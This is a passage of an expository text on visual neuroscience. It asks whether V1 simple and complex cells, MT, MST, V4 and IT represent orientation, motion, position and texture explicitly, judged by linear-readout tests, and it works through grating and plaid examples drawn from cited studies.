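Emerson, Bergen and Adelson (1992), in *Directionally Selective Complex Cells and the Computation of Motion Energy*, tested the motion energy model by recording from direction-selective complex cells in cats while showing the animals one or two bars. The cells' responses were quite similar to the model's predictions.

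### Gratings at every phase

Suppose that two linear filters prefer vertical and have phases of 0 and 90 degrees. To a vertical grating with phase φ, they respond with

f₀ = cos φ and f₉₀ = sin φ

Both filters give zero for a horizontal grating, whose light and dark bars cancel.

A linear readout of the filters computes a weighted sum S. If the grating's phase shifts by half a cycle, both filters change sign, and S becomes −S. The readout classifies both gratings as vertical only if S and −S both exceed its threshold θ, which is possible only if θ is negative. But a horizontal grating gives a sum of zero, which is above any negative threshold, so the readout would classify it as vertical too. Adding two filters that prefer horizontal does not help, because their responses also change sign when the phase shifts by half a cycle. If the two orientations are equally common, a linear readout can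 at best correctly classify all the gratings of one orientation and half of the other, which is 3 out of 4, the same score as in the exclusive-or example.

Now replace the filters with four half-squared simple cells, with preferred phases of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The cell with preferred phase φ₀ responds with

r = max(0, cos(φ − φ₀))²

The responses at a few phases are:

| Grating | f₀ | f₉₀ | Cell at 0° | Cell at 90° | Cell at 180° | Cell at 270° | Sum of cells |
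|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical, phase 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vertical, phase 30° | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vertical, phase 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vertical, phase 210° | −0.87 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Horizontal, any phase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The responses of the four simple cells add up to 1 for a vertical grating at every phase and 0 for a horizontal one, so a readout with four equal weights and a threshold of 0.5 is always right. For the vertical grating, the cells at 0 and 180 degrees together give cos² φ, because one responds when the cosine is positive and the other when it is negative. The other two cells give sin² φ in the same way, and the two squares add up to 1. This sum is the output of the energy model. A complex cell that adds up these four simple cells therefore performs a linear readout of orientation.

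The squaring is convenient but not necessary. With rectification alone, the four responses to a vertical grating add up to between 1 and about 1.41, depending on the phase, and the same threshold still works.

The threshold of 0.5 works only if contrast is fixed. At a quarter of the contrast, each filter gives a quarter of its response, and the sum of squares falls to one sixteenth. As with neurons A and B earlier, the solution is to subtract the responses of a matching set of cells that prefer horizontal. Recordings suggest that V1 can support this kind of comparison. Pohl and colleagues cite a study in which the responses of individual V1 neurons changed with contrast, but a decoder could still recover orientation from the population at any contrast.

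### Simple cells get the credit, if a stage ends with spikes

V1 meets both parts of the definition for orientation across phases. A linear readout of model V1 simple cells always gives the correct orientation, which no linear readout of an idealised LGN can do.

By the formal test, complex cells are not distinct from the simple cells that provide their input. Orientation is easy to extract from the responses of both, and in this example accuracy is already perfect for simple cells, so it can't improve for complex cells.

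This result depends on where one stage ends and the next begins, even though the arithmetic stays the same. If the first stage ends with the linear filters, before rectification, the squaring belongs to the complex cell, as in the usual way of writing the energy model. The best linear readout of the first stage then scores 0.75, the second stage scores 1, and complex cells are the first to represent orientation explicitly. The voltage inside a simple cell resembles the filter's output, and its spikes resemble the rectified version. Since the next cell receives the spikes, the boundary after rectification seems the better choice, at least on the output reading.

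Complex cells still make orientation easier to use in ways the test does not measure. Suppose a downstream neuron received input from only one cell. A complex cell that prefers vertical would be enough to tell vertical from horizontal at any phase, but every simple cell is silent for half of all vertical gratings. A decoder class that allowed only single-cell readouts would therefore distinguish complex cells from simple cells. Suppose instead that the neuron had to learn its weights from examples at phase 0 only. Of the four simple cells, only the one at 0 degrees would be active, so the others might get no weight, and the neuron would then miss vertical gratings at phase 180. A neuron that learned from complex cells would generalise to every phase immediately.

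### The same comparison on photographs of faces

Quaia and Krauzlis (2024), in *Object recognition in primates*, ran a version of this comparison on photographs to find out whether signals from the LGN or V1 could help an animal notice a face in its peripheral vision. They built several models of early visual processing and trained the same kind of linear classifier on each to tell 1,756 faces from 1,502 other images, such as animals, fruit and tools. The images varied in position, size, tilt and background. The researchers trained each classifier on half of the images and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits.

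Their simple-cell model had oriented filters at four phases, each followed by half-wave rectification. With images shrunk by up to half and tilted by up to 45 degrees, its median accuracy was 89% on a grey background and 82% on blurred scenes. The complex-cell model, which added up the responses at the four phases, did almost as well. A model of LGN cells, with circular fields and rectification, was up to 20 percentage points less accurate than the simple-cell model. The model with oriented filters but no rectification did worse still.

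The comparison between simple cells with and without rectification is especially useful because the two models carry exactly the same information, so the difference in accuracy comes from the format. A filter's output determines the rectified responses of the two opposite cells, and subtracting one response from the other recovers that output. Because the subtraction is a weighted sum, a linear readout of the rectified cells can do everything a linear readout of the filters can do, and more.

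The models also differed in size, which complicates some of the other comparisons. The simple-cell model had 7,088 units and the LGN model had 886, so some of the gap between their results could be due to size. Size can't explain the poor result of the unrectified model, which had 3,544 units, four times as many as the LGN model and twice as many as the complex-cell model.

The task was to find faces, so the experiment doesn't directly show that orientation is explicit. It does suggest that the argument about gratings applies to natural images, where good performance required both oriented filters and rectification. On the blurred scenes, the simple-cell model reached 82%, well below the 99% that AlexNet, an artificial neural network from 2012, reached with the same classifier.

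### Two populations in one area

The definition compares areas, but under its formal conditions A and U could also be two groups of cells in the same area, provided that one provides input to the other. We need this to compare simple and complex cells, because both lie in V1. If we treat V1 as a single unit, we can only say that orientation becomes explicit somewhere between its input and its output.

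Layers of the cortex are natural candidates for such groups. Most signals from the LGN arrive in layer 4, which provides much of the input to the layers above it. *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex* simulates these two stages. Most of its layer 4 cells behave as simple cells and most of its layer 2/3 cells as complex cells, consistent with the bias physiologists find in cats.

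*Comparison of orientation encoding across layers within single columns of primate V1* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from 1,833 V1 neurons in two anaesthetised monkeys, made over five sessions using probes with hundreds of recording sites. Decoders used groups of ten neighbouring neurons to tell apart pairs of orientations. In four sessions, the probe stayed largely within a column of cells that preferred similar orientations. In those sessions, decoding was more accurate from layer 4C, where cells behaved more like simple cells, than from the layers above and below it, wherever there was enough data to compare them. Its advantage over layer 2/3 was about 9 to 17 percentage points. In the fifth session, where preferred orientation changed with depth, decoding was less accurate from layer 4C than from the other layers.

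This difference probably has little to do with format, even though we might expect orientation to become easier to read at each step. Cells in layer 4C were about as selective for orientation as cells elsewhere, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the advantage to more reliable responses from trial to trial. The experiment also removed the problem that complex cells solve, which is that a simple cell's response depends on the phase of the grating. The gratings drifted, and the decoders used each neuron's total spike count over one second, during which at least one full cycle of bars crossed the field. A count over a full cycle hardly depends on the starting phase, even in a simple cell. Testing what complex cells contribute would require decoding from responses to stationary gratings at phases not used in training, or from spike counts over a small fraction of a cycle.

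### Complex cells lose phase

A vertical grating has a light bar in the middle of the field at phase 0 and a dark one at phase 180. Simple cells make the two easy to tell apart, because the response of the cell at 0 degrees minus the response of the cell at 180 degrees is positive for the light bar and negative for the dark one. The complex cell responds with 1 to both, so no readout of its response, however powerful, can distinguish them.

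Pohl and colleagues give complex cells as an example of invariance, and they also provide a way to measure it. Let s be the feature of interest, n another feature and r the response. The invariance of r to n is

1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

Here H(r | s) is the variability left in the response once s is fixed, and I(n; r | s) is the part of it that n explains. For an ideal complex cell with some noise, the phase of a vertical grating explains none of the remaining variability, so invariance is 1. For a simple cell, phase explains much of it, so invariance is well below 1.

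Neurons become increasingly selective from the retina to the simple cell, but Hubel and Wiesel noticed that complex cells are less selective about position than the simple cells that provide their input. They thought this might help an animal recognise a shape wherever it appears, without needing thousands of cells for each shape, one for every position.

V1 as a whole still carries phase information, because its simple cells do. Whether a downstream area can use that information depends on which V1 cells project to it. The trade-off Marr described therefore applies to the complex cells and to any area that receives input only from them.

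### Two classes or a continuum?

So far I have treated simple and complex cells as separate kinds, but physiologists disagree about whether they are.

Researchers usually classify a cell as simple or complex by showing it a drifting grating and computing its modulation ratio, F1/F0. F0 is the average firing rate, and F1 is the size of the rise and fall in firing as each bar passes. *Pooling strategies in V1 can account for the functional and structural diversity* gives the standard rule that a cell is simple if its ratio is above 1 and complex if it is below 1. The half-squared simple cell in the example has a ratio of about 1.7, and the ideal complex cell has a ratio of 0.

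When physiologists plot the ratios of many V1 cells, they get two peaks, one on each side of 1. The peaks suggest two classes of cell, but the threshold for firing could also produce them even if the cells' inputs varied smoothly.

Suppose that a drifting grating raises a cell's voltage by 10 millivolts on average, that the cell fires in proportion to any voltage above 8 millivolts, and that the voltage also swings up and down as the bars pass. Cells that differ only in the size of the swing have these ratios:

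| Swing (mV) | Swing ÷ average voltage | F1/F0 of the spikes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1.45 |

The threshold increases the differences between cells with small voltage swings and reduces the differences between cells with large ones. Cells whose voltage ratios are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8 all end up with spike ratios between 1.3 and 1.45, which helps create a peak on the simple side. Similarly, modulation ratios in the simulation of cat V1 have two peaks when calculated from spikes but only one when calculated from voltage, and recordings from real cells reportedly agree.

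Recent recordings from inside cells give some support both to the view that simple and complex cells are distinct classes and to the view that they lie on a continuum. Cagnol and colleagues classified 49 cells in cats by their modulation ratio and by whether bright and dark stimuli excited separate parts of the receptive field. The two methods agreed on every cell, 16 simple and 33 complex. This shows that the labels reflect a real difference, although two ways of dividing a continuum could also agree in a sample of this size. The same study found large differences among complex cells. In the upper layers, their responses to large stimuli were much weaker than the sum of their responses to the parts. In the deep layers, complex cells summed the parts almost linearly, as simple cells did.

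A cell's classification as simple or complex can also change with the stimulus. *Synaptic Basis for Contrast-Dependent Shifts in Functional Identity in Mouse V1* reports that complex cells in mice became more sensitive to phase at lower contrast, as earlier studies had found in cats and monkeys. The change appeared in the cells' voltage as well as their spikes, so the firing threshold cannot fully explain it.

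If simple and complex cells formed a continuum, it would be harder to treat complex cells as a separate stage, but V1 could still represent orientation explicitly. For example, a cell halfway between the two types might add up the responses of simple cells with phases of 0 and 90 degrees. It would be silent for vertical gratings at phases between 180 and 270 degrees. A second cell that adds up the simple cells at 180 and 270 degrees would cover that gap, and the two cells' responses would always add up to 1. If complex cells at low contrast behave like these intermediate cells, a downstream neuron would need input from several of them to read orientation at every phase.

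## Do motion areas represent motion explicitly?

The answer depends on what "motion" means. It could mean the direction in which a single edge drifts, the direction or speed of a whole pattern, the expansion of the scene as an observer walks forward, or the path of an object that jumps from place to place. These features seem to become easy to read at different stages of visual processing. Researchers link motion most closely to MT, but for the simplest feature, the direction of a single edge, MT adds little to the input it receives from V1.

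### V1 already makes direction explicit

*Compound Stimuli Reveal the Structure of Visual Motion Selectivity in Macaque MT* (Zaharia, Goris and colleagues, 2019) states that neurons in the primate retina and LGN respond without regard to direction. Some V1 neurons are strongly direction-selective, and the motion energy model describes their responses well. A neuron that added the responses of V1 cells preferring rightward motion and subtracted the responses of those preferring leftward motion could signal which way a grating was drifting. V1 therefore seems to meet both parts of the definition for this feature.

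MT has a much larger share of direction-selective cells than V1. In *Direction and Orientation Selectivity of Neurons in Visual Area MT*, Albright found direction selectivity in all 110 MT neurons he tested. But a larger share is not enough for distinctness, because a linear readout of V1 can give zero weight to the cells that aren't direction-selective.

MT could still add something if it detected motion over longer distances. *Structure and Function of Visual Area MT* (Born and Bradley, 2005) notes that MT receptive fields are roughly ten times as wide as those in V1, and early experiments with flashed bars suggested that MT cells stayed direction-selective across larger jumps. *Comparison of the Spatial Limits on Direction Selectivity in Visual Areas* reports a more direct test. The experimenters flashed patterns of random dots in sequence, shifting the dots each time so that they appeared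 to move at 16 or 32 degrees per second. Larger shifts reduced the difference between a neuron's responses to its preferred and opposite directions. The largest shift that still produced a direction-selective response was between 0.25 and 1 degree for the great majority of neurons in both areas, and the averages were almost identical. The study concludes that MT inherits its basic direction selectivity from V1.

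The comparison has two weaknesses. The V1 recordings came from anaesthetised monkeys and the MT recordings from awake ones. *Evidence for long-range spatiotemporal interactions in infant and adult visual cortex* also notes that the studies reporting similar limits in V1 and MT used dense displays of small elements, while the earlier work used single bars, so part of the disagreement may come from the difference in stimuli.

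Other evidence favours inheritance. *Optimal speed estimation in natural image movies predicts human performance* describes an experiment on the V1 complex cells whose axons run to MT. These cells had essentially the same distribution of direction selectivity as MT neurons. In people, looking at one direction of motion for a while weakens the brain's response to that direction. *Spatial specificity and inheritance of adaptation in human visual cortex* reports how far this effect spreads across the visual field. If the effect arose within MT, it should spread over the width of MT's large receptive fields. Instead, the spread was similar in V1 and MT, although for one of the two kinds of stimulus it reached slightly further in MT, which suggests a small contribution from MT itself.

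V1 is not MT's only source of input. Born and Bradley review experiments in which some MT neurons remained direction-selective after V1 was removed or inactivated. In some of these experiments, damage to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, abolished the remaining signals, so they seem to have come through it. This additional input does not help MT pass the test for distinctness, because it can only raise the accuracy that MT has to exceed.

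### The aperture problem

The direction of a whole pattern is harder to obtain. A long edge seen through a small window appears to move at right angles to its length, whichever way the object is really moving, because movement along the edge changes nothing inside the window. This is called the aperture problem, and it affects V1 because each cell there responds to only a small patch of the image.

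Suppose that an object moves at speed S in direction θ. An edge whose perpendicular points in direction φ then appears to move at speed

s = S · cos(θ − φ)

One edge gives one equation with two unknowns, S and θ, so many different motions of the object look the same through the window. A second edge with a different orientation gives a second equation, and the two equations together determine S and θ.

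For example, suppose that two overlaid gratings belong to the same rigid pattern. One drifts at 8.66 degrees per second in a direction 30 degrees below rightward, and the other drifts at 5 degrees per second in a direction 60 degrees below rightward. If the pattern's velocity is x to the right and y downward, the gratings require that

- 0.866x + 0.5y = 8.66
- 0.5x + 0.866y = 5

The only solution is x = 10 and y = 0, so the pattern is moving straight to the right at 10 degrees per second, even though both gratings appear to drift downward. On a graph of x against y, each equation is a straight line and the solution is the point where the lines cross, which is why the method is called the intersection of constraints.

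Averaging the two velocities would give the wrong answer, 6.6 degrees per second in a direction 41 degrees below rightward. When the gratings drift at equal angles on either side of the pattern's direction, averaging gives the right direction but the wrong speed.

### Component cells and pattern cells

In *The Analysis of Moving Visual Patterns*, Movshon, Adelson and colleagues (1985) used overlaid gratings, which they called plaids, to find out which of these motions neurons signal. They first measured each neuron's tuning curve for the direction of a single grating, then showed it plaids moving in different directions. In a 90-degree plaid, the two gratings drift 45 degrees to either side of the pattern's direction.

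If a neuron responds to the separate gratings in a plaid, its response to the plaid should be the sum of its responses to each grating alone. Its tuning curve for plaids would have two peaks, each 45 degrees from its preferred direction for gratings. A neuron that responds to the motion of the whole pattern should have the same single peak for plaids as for gratings. Movshon and colleagues called the first type component direction-selective and the second type pattern direction-selective.

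To classify a neuron, they calculated how well its actual responses to plaids correlated with each prediction. The two predictions can also correlate with each other, so the researchers used partial correlations, which remove this overlap. The partial correlation for the pattern prediction is

R_p = (r_p − r_c · r_pc) / √[(1 − r_c²)(1 − r_pc²)]

Here r_p and r_c are the data's correlations with the pattern and component predictions, and r_pc is the correlation between the two predictions. Swapping r_p and r_c gives the partial correlation for the component prediction. If r_p is 0.3, r_c is 0.9 and r_pc is 0.4, the partial correlations are about −0.15 for pattern and 0.89 for component. The apparent resemblance to a pattern cell therefore came entirely from the correlation between the two predictions.

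None of the 69 V1 neurons tested in cats and monkeys was clearly a pattern cell. Most had a component correlation close to 1 and a pattern correlation close to 0. One cat neuron did not respond at all to a plaid moving in the direction it preferred for gratings.

They tested 108 MT neurons with 135-degree plaids because MT neurons are more broadly tuned, which makes the two predictions hard to tell apart with 90-degree plaids. About 40% were component cells and about 25% were pattern cells. One pattern cell responded best to a plaid whose gratings each drifted 67.5 degrees away from the cell's preferred direction, although neither grating had much effect by itself. Most of the remaining neurons were too broadly tuned for the test to classify.

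Even with better measurements, many cells would probably fall between the two types. Wang and Movshon (2016), in *Properties of pattern and component direction-selective cells in area MT*, analysed 792 MT neurons and described a continuum from component cells to pattern cells.

Movshon and colleagues also found signs of two stages in human perception. They had people look at a grating drifting to the right, then tested them with 120-degree plaids that also moved to the right. People could detect the plaids about as easily as before, but one of the plaid's gratings now needed much higher contrast before they saw the two move together as a single pattern instead of sliding over each other. So detection seems to depend on the motion of the separate gratings, while seeing a coherent pattern seems to depend on the motion of the whole.

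### Can a linear readout find pattern direction in V1?

In the plaid recordings, no single V1 neuron in the sample signalled pattern motion. This is often taken to show that pattern motion first becomes explicit in MT, but that doesn't follow, because the definition allows a weighted sum over many neurons.

Suppose that V1 has six groups of component cells whose preferred directions are 60 degrees apart. Each group responds with 1 to a grating drifting in its preferred direction and with 0 to any other grating, and its response to a plaid is the sum of its responses to the two gratings. To find out whether something is moving to the right, a readout can weight each group by the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and rightward. These are the results for single gratings and 120-degree plaids:

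| Direction of motion, measured from rightward | Sum for a grating | Directions of the plaid's gratings | Sum for the plaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | −60° and 60° | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0° and 120° | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 60° and 180° | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
| 180° | −1 | 120° and 240° | −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

With a threshold of 0.75, the readout is right about every grating and every plaid, even though all of its inputs are component cells. Real V1 neurons respond less to plaids than this assumes. Movshon and colleagues found that their responses to plaids were on average 25% to 40% below the sum of their responses to the separate gratings. That would lower the sum for the rightward plaid to between 0.6 and 0.75. A threshold of 0.55 would still work but would leave little room for noise.

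This readout ignores speed, so it would give the wrong direction, down and to the right, for the plaid in the earlier example. A better readout gives a weight of 1 to every V1 cell whose preferred direction and speed satisfy the cosine equation for a pattern moving right at 10 degrees per second, and 0 to every other cell. If both gratings in a plaid fit the equation, the sum is 2. If the plaid has any other velocity, at most one grating can fit, because the two constraint lines cross at only one point, so the sum is at most 1. A threshold of 1.5 therefore picks out the plaids moving right at 10 degrees per second.

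If V1 worked like this, it would already represent the velocity of plaids explicitly, and MT would fail the test for distinctness, as complex cells did when compared with simple cells. But the example assumes that V1 cells are narrowly tuned and free of noise, and that contrast is fixed. If responses grew in proportion to contrast, a single grating at twice the contrast could also produce a sum of 2. To find out how well plaid velocity can be decoded from real V1 neurons compared with MT neurons, an experimenter would have to record from many cells in both areas, fit a linear decoder to each population and test the decoders on new patterns.

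Pattern cells would have an advantage even if both decoders did equally well after enough training. A neuron trained only on single gratings could classify them all correctly using just the input from V1 cells that prefer rightward motion. It would then fail to respond to a 120-degree plaid moving to the right and would wrongly respond to plaids moving 60 degrees to either side. If it were trained on input from MT pattern cells instead, it would classify the plaids correctly without further training.

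### Models of the step from V1 to MT

The best-known model of pattern cells, by Eero Simoncelli and David Heeger, works much like the second readout. Each model MT neuron adds up inputs from V1 neurons whose preferred directions differ but are all consistent with the same pattern velocity. It then rectifies the sum and divides it by the pooled activity of other neurons.

Born and Bradley describe the same idea in terms of frequencies. A drifting grating has a spatial frequency, the number of bars per degree, and a temporal frequency, the number of bars that pass a point each second. These two frequencies and the grating's direction place it at a single point in a three-dimensional space. All the gratings that make up a rigid moving pattern lie on one plane through the origin of this space, and the tilt of the plane gives the pattern's velocity. A model MT neuron adds up the responses of the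 V1 cells whose preferred gratings lie on or near that plane.

If MT neurons only computed a weighted sum of V1's output and applied a threshold, pattern velocity would already be explicit in V1, and MT would just be reading it out. Raising the sum to a power would not change this, because a larger positive sum would still give a larger result. Dividing by the activity of other MT neurons could change it, because that activity is not generally such a sum.

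A simpler model by Nicole Rust and colleagues (2006) places more of the computation in V1. As Zaharia and colleagues describe it, the model explains responses to gratings and plaids at a single temporal frequency using suppression from opposing directions and normalization that depends on direction. The suppression amounts to negative weights, like those in the table. If the normalization happens in V1, the signals V1 sends to MT already include its effects, so this model also implies that a linear readout of V1 could find pattern direction.

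Zaharia and colleagues tested these ideas on recordings from 21 V1 neurons and more than 100 MT neurons. They compared two models of how an MT neuron combines its inputs. In the velocity-separable model, the neuron's preferred frequencies follow the tilted plane for one velocity. In the frequency-separable model, the neuron prefers the same temporal frequency whatever the direction and spatial frequency. On average, the two models explained MT responses to single gratings equally well. When the data included responses to plaids, the velocity-separable model was better for 86% of pattern cells, and the frequency-separable model did not reproduce pattern selectivity at all.

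But a weighted sum of V1 inputs could not explain everything. The researchers also varied direction while adjusting the drift rates so that every stimulus stayed on the neuron's preferred velocity plane. A strict version of the Simoncelli-Heeger model predicts broad tuning for both gratings and plaids under these conditions, but pattern cells were broadly tuned only for plaids. Normalization in V1 alone could not account for this, so the model also needed normalization in MT, which the researchers think may come from recurrent interactions among MT neurons.

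The timing of the responses fits this explanation. Smith, Majaj and Movshon (2005), in *Dynamics of motion signaling by neurons in macaque area MT*, found that pattern cells began to respond only 6 milliseconds later than component cells on average, but that their selectivity for patterns took longer to develop. Zaharia and colleagues cite another study in which this selectivity appeared about 70 milliseconds after a neuron's first response. That is a long time for a single pass from V1 to MT, so a pattern cell's full response probably takes more than one step to compute. This strengthens the case that MT represents motion explicitly, but a single weighted sum of V1 responses might still give the pattern's direction fairly accurately.

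Born and Bradley also discuss the opposite possibility, that V1 solves the aperture problem itself and MT only pools the results. Some V1 cells are end-stopped, meaning they respond to the end of a line but not to a long line that runs through the receptive field. Line ends and corners move in the same direction as the object they belong to, so even a single end-stopped cell could avoid the aperture problem and signal the true direction of some objects. The absence of pattern cells in V1 doesn't rule this out, because a plaid made of two wide gratings has no line ends. Born and Bradley suspect that both mechanisms may operate, depending on the stimulus.

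### Speed

The speed of a grating is its temporal frequency divided by its spatial frequency. If eight bars pass a point each second, a grating with one bar per degree moves at 8 degrees per second, and a grating with two bars per degree moves at 4. A neuron that prefers eight bars per second at every bar width will therefore prefer a higher speed for wide bars than for narrow ones.

Most V1 neurons behave roughly this way. Zaharia and colleagues measured how far each neuron's preferred spatial frequency shifted when they changed the temporal frequency. A score of 1 meant that the neuron consistently preferred the same speed, and a score of 0 meant that it preferred the same spatial frequency regardless of speed. The average was 0.08 for 13 V1 neurons and 0.50 for 39 MT neurons. Individual MT neurons therefore separate speed from bar width better than V1 neurons do, but many are far from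 perfect at it.

V1 contains some speed-tuned cells. *Natural motion trajectory enhances the coding of speed in primate extrastriate cortex* reports only seven, or 8% of its V1 sample, compared with about 25% in an earlier study of macaques. Even a small share might be enough for a linear readout, so the higher average in MT does not establish distinctness for speed, just as its larger share of direction-selective cells did not for direction.

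### Optic flow in MST

Many MST neurons respond selectively to optic flow, such as the expansion or rotation of the whole scene. Pasternak and Tadin (2020), in *Linking Neuronal Direction Selectivity to Perceptual Decisions About Visual Motion*, cite work suggesting that MST combines optic flow with signals from the balance organs of the inner ear as the observer moves.

Whether MST is distinct from MT depends on how much the optic flow varies. Suppose the task is to tell expansion from contraction, and the centre of the flow is always in the middle of the visual field. During expansion, everything then moves away from the middle. A readout of MT could tell the two apart by giving positive weights to cells that prefer outward motion at their own location and negative weights to cells that prefer inward motion. Expansion would then already be explicit in MT.

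This stops working if the centre can be anywhere. An expansion produces rightward motion at a given spot when its centre is to the left of that spot, and leftward motion when its centre is to the right. A contraction produces the same motions with the centres reversed. If all centres are equally likely, and each MT cell responds only to motion within a small patch, the cell's average response is the same for expansion and contraction, and so is the average of any weighted sum of MT responses. As with circular LGN fields and gratings, no linear readout can always be right.

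MST would therefore be distinct from MT in representing expansion, wherever its centre is, if a linear readout could detect it better from MST responses than from MT responses. MST's large receptive fields make this plausible. But a neuron's response to expansion around one point is not enough to show it, because a weighted sum of MT cells could respond the same way.

### Motion signals outside MT and MST

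MT is also not the only area outside V1 with many direction-selective neurons. In 1985, Movshon and colleagues cited work that found very few in V3, but Pasternak and Tadin cite later work indicating that they are more common in V3 than in V1. Born and Bradley say that V3 and its neighbour V3A both send signals to MT. Either area could do some of the processing that researchers credit to MT, so a full test of distinctness would have to include both among MT's inputs.

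V4 may represent a kind of motion that MT does not. Hedges, Gartshteyn and colleagues (2011) showed monkeys small patches in which a pattern drifted while the patch itself jumped across the screen in the same or the opposite direction. People find the long-range motion of the patch more noticeable, but MT neurons responded to the local drift. When the researchers replaced the drifting patterns with static flashes, leaving only the jumps, MT neurons were on average not direction-selective. This fits the earlier finding that most MT neurons lose direction selectivity when dots shift by more than about 1 degree.

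Bigelow (2023), in *The role of V4 in object motion processing*, reports recordings from V4 with similar stimuli. Earlier studies had found direction selectivity in 15% to 30% of V4 neurons, even though V4 lies on the route that processes form. Many of the 115 neurons Bigelow sampled from two monkeys signalled the direction in which the patch jumped, even when the pattern inside it drifted the other way. Few neurons reliably signalled both kinds of motion. In further recordings, the responses of a few V4 neurons were enough to decode an object's direction accurately on single trials across a range of speeds.

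V4 thus seems to meet the extractability condition for the long-range motion of objects, and its code for this feature differs from MT's. The recordings do not show whether V4 is the first area to make this motion explicit. An object's position at any moment is easy to read from V1's map of the visual field, but finding the direction of a jump requires comparing the object's positions at two times. V4 might make this comparison itself or receive the result from another area.

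## Is explicitness all-or-none or a matter of degree?

On the *absolutist* reading, a feature is explicit in an area if and only if one readout step is enough to obtain it. On the *graded* reading, a feature is more explicit the easier it is to read out. The formal criteria contain both ideas. Extractability sets a threshold τ, which an area either reaches or misses. Distinctness compares two accuracies, which makes sense only if a feature can be easier to read out in one place than in another.

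### The case for each reading

A hyperplane either separates two sets of average responses or it doesn't, which favours the all-or-none reading. No choice of weights could separate the 45-degree edge from the vertical and horizontal ones, and adding one unit solved the exclusive-or problem completely. The all-or-none reading also keeps the word "explicit" useful. A linear readout of the retina can probably tell faces from houses slightly better than chance. If explicitness came only in degrees, the retina would then represent faces explicitly to a small degree, which the definition was meant to rule out.

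The best argument for the graded reading is that downstream neurons have to work with single noisy responses. In the first section, the difference in firing between neurons A and B showed whether an edge was closer to vertical or to horizontal. That readout was right in all four cases, but it used average firing rates. If the spike counts vary as much as they do in V1 and the readout picks at random when they are equal, one second of firing gives the right answer on about 98% of trials for a high-contrast edge but only 82% for a faint one. With four such pairs of neurons, the readout would be right about 98% of the time for the faint edge too. The format is the same in every case, but a downstream neuron's potential accuracy depends on contrast, counting time and the number of neurons.

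Recordings often give intermediate results. *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* reports that linear decoders could tell animals from inanimate objects, and large objects from small ones, "to an extent" even from early areas of monkey visual cortex. The paper describes these categories as partially untangled there, and suggests that simple visual features differ enough between the categories to help a readout. If explicitness were all-or-none, the categories would have to be either explicit or not in these areas, and any cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary.

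The graded measure seems more basic, because anyone who knows the accuracies can apply a threshold later but can't recover the accuracies from a list of passes and fails.

### Position and size in IT

Ha Hong and his co-workers at MIT tested the common view that the ventral pathway, the route from V1 to IT, gradually discards information about an object's position and size to recognise the object anywhere. They used 5,760 images of 64 three-dimensional objects from eight categories: animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. They varied each object's position, size and pose by a small, medium or large amount and placed it on a randomly chosen photograph, so the background gave no clue to the category.

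They recorded responses to these images in monkey V4 and IT. For each task they fitted a linear decoder, using classifiers for categories and regressions for continuous properties such as position. For comparison, they also used a model of V1 and the raw pixels. In one comparison of how well V4 and IT separated pairs of images, they used all 126 V4 sites and random samples of 126 IT sites, so that IT would not benefit from a larger sample.

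IT did better than the earlier stages on every property measured, including position and size, so position becomes *more* explicit along the same pathway that makes identity explicit. Background clutter is a likely reason. V1's map of the visual field makes it easy to find a lone patch on a blank screen, but in a cluttered photograph the map contains edges everywhere, and a readout has to distinguish the object's edges from the rest.

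The same ordering appeared in an artificial neural network that the team trained only to categorise photographs. Its top hidden layer gave the best linear readout on every task, including those unrelated to category. Learning to separate objects from their surroundings may therefore make several properties easier to read out at once.

In the 2015 doctoral thesis *Neural mechanisms underlying core visual perception of objects*, Hong also compared monkey responses with human judgements of category, identity, position, size and viewing angle across hundreds of tasks. Weighted sums of IT responses predicted which tasks people found easy or hard.

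*Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure* also reports that response patterns in monkey IT code overall luminance, area and aspect ratio as well as shape. Experience can make such properties easier to decode. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* compared IT responses in monkeys with and without training on objects. Linear decoding of position and size was better in the trained group, with a 20.5% higher score for vertical position. Under an all-or-none definition, this improvement would count only if it crossed the threshold for explicitness.

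But later areas do not always have an advantage. *Position Information Encoded by Population Activity in Hierarchical Visual Areas* used fMRI in people and found that activity in high-level areas predicted an object's position about as accurately as activity in low-level areas, especially along the horizontal axis. The paper also explains why large receptive fields need not destroy position information. A neuron with a large receptive field provides little information about where an object is, but each object activates more of these neurons. If the receptive fields cover the visual field evenly, then in theory the population as a whole loses no precision.

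The MIT result also does not establish distinctness in the strict sense. The 126 sampled V4 sites are a tiny part of V4, which is only one of IT's inputs. V4 receptive fields are also smaller than those in IT, so a sample of that size may cover parts of the image poorly. The experiment shows a difference of degree, in that position is easier to read from a small sample of IT than from an equally small sample of V4.

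### Texture in V2

For a long time, researchers had trouble distinguishing V2 from V1 by its responses. Freeman and colleagues (2013) found a difference using synthetic textures, and later experiments have used the same method. In the procedure described in *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys*, a program runs a photograph of a texture, such as bark or gravel, through a model of V1 simple and complex cells. It measures statistics of the model cells' outputs, including joint statistics, which describe how the outputs of different cells vary together. It then starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the statistics match those of the photograph. Matching only the spectrum, meaning the amount of contrast at each orientation and bar width, produces a "noise" image. Also matching the joint statistics produces a "naturalistic" texture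 that often looks much like the original. Different starting noise gives different samples of the same texture family.

Freeman and colleagues compared each neuron's responses to the two kinds of image using a modulation index:

MI = (naturalistic − noise) / (naturalistic + noise)

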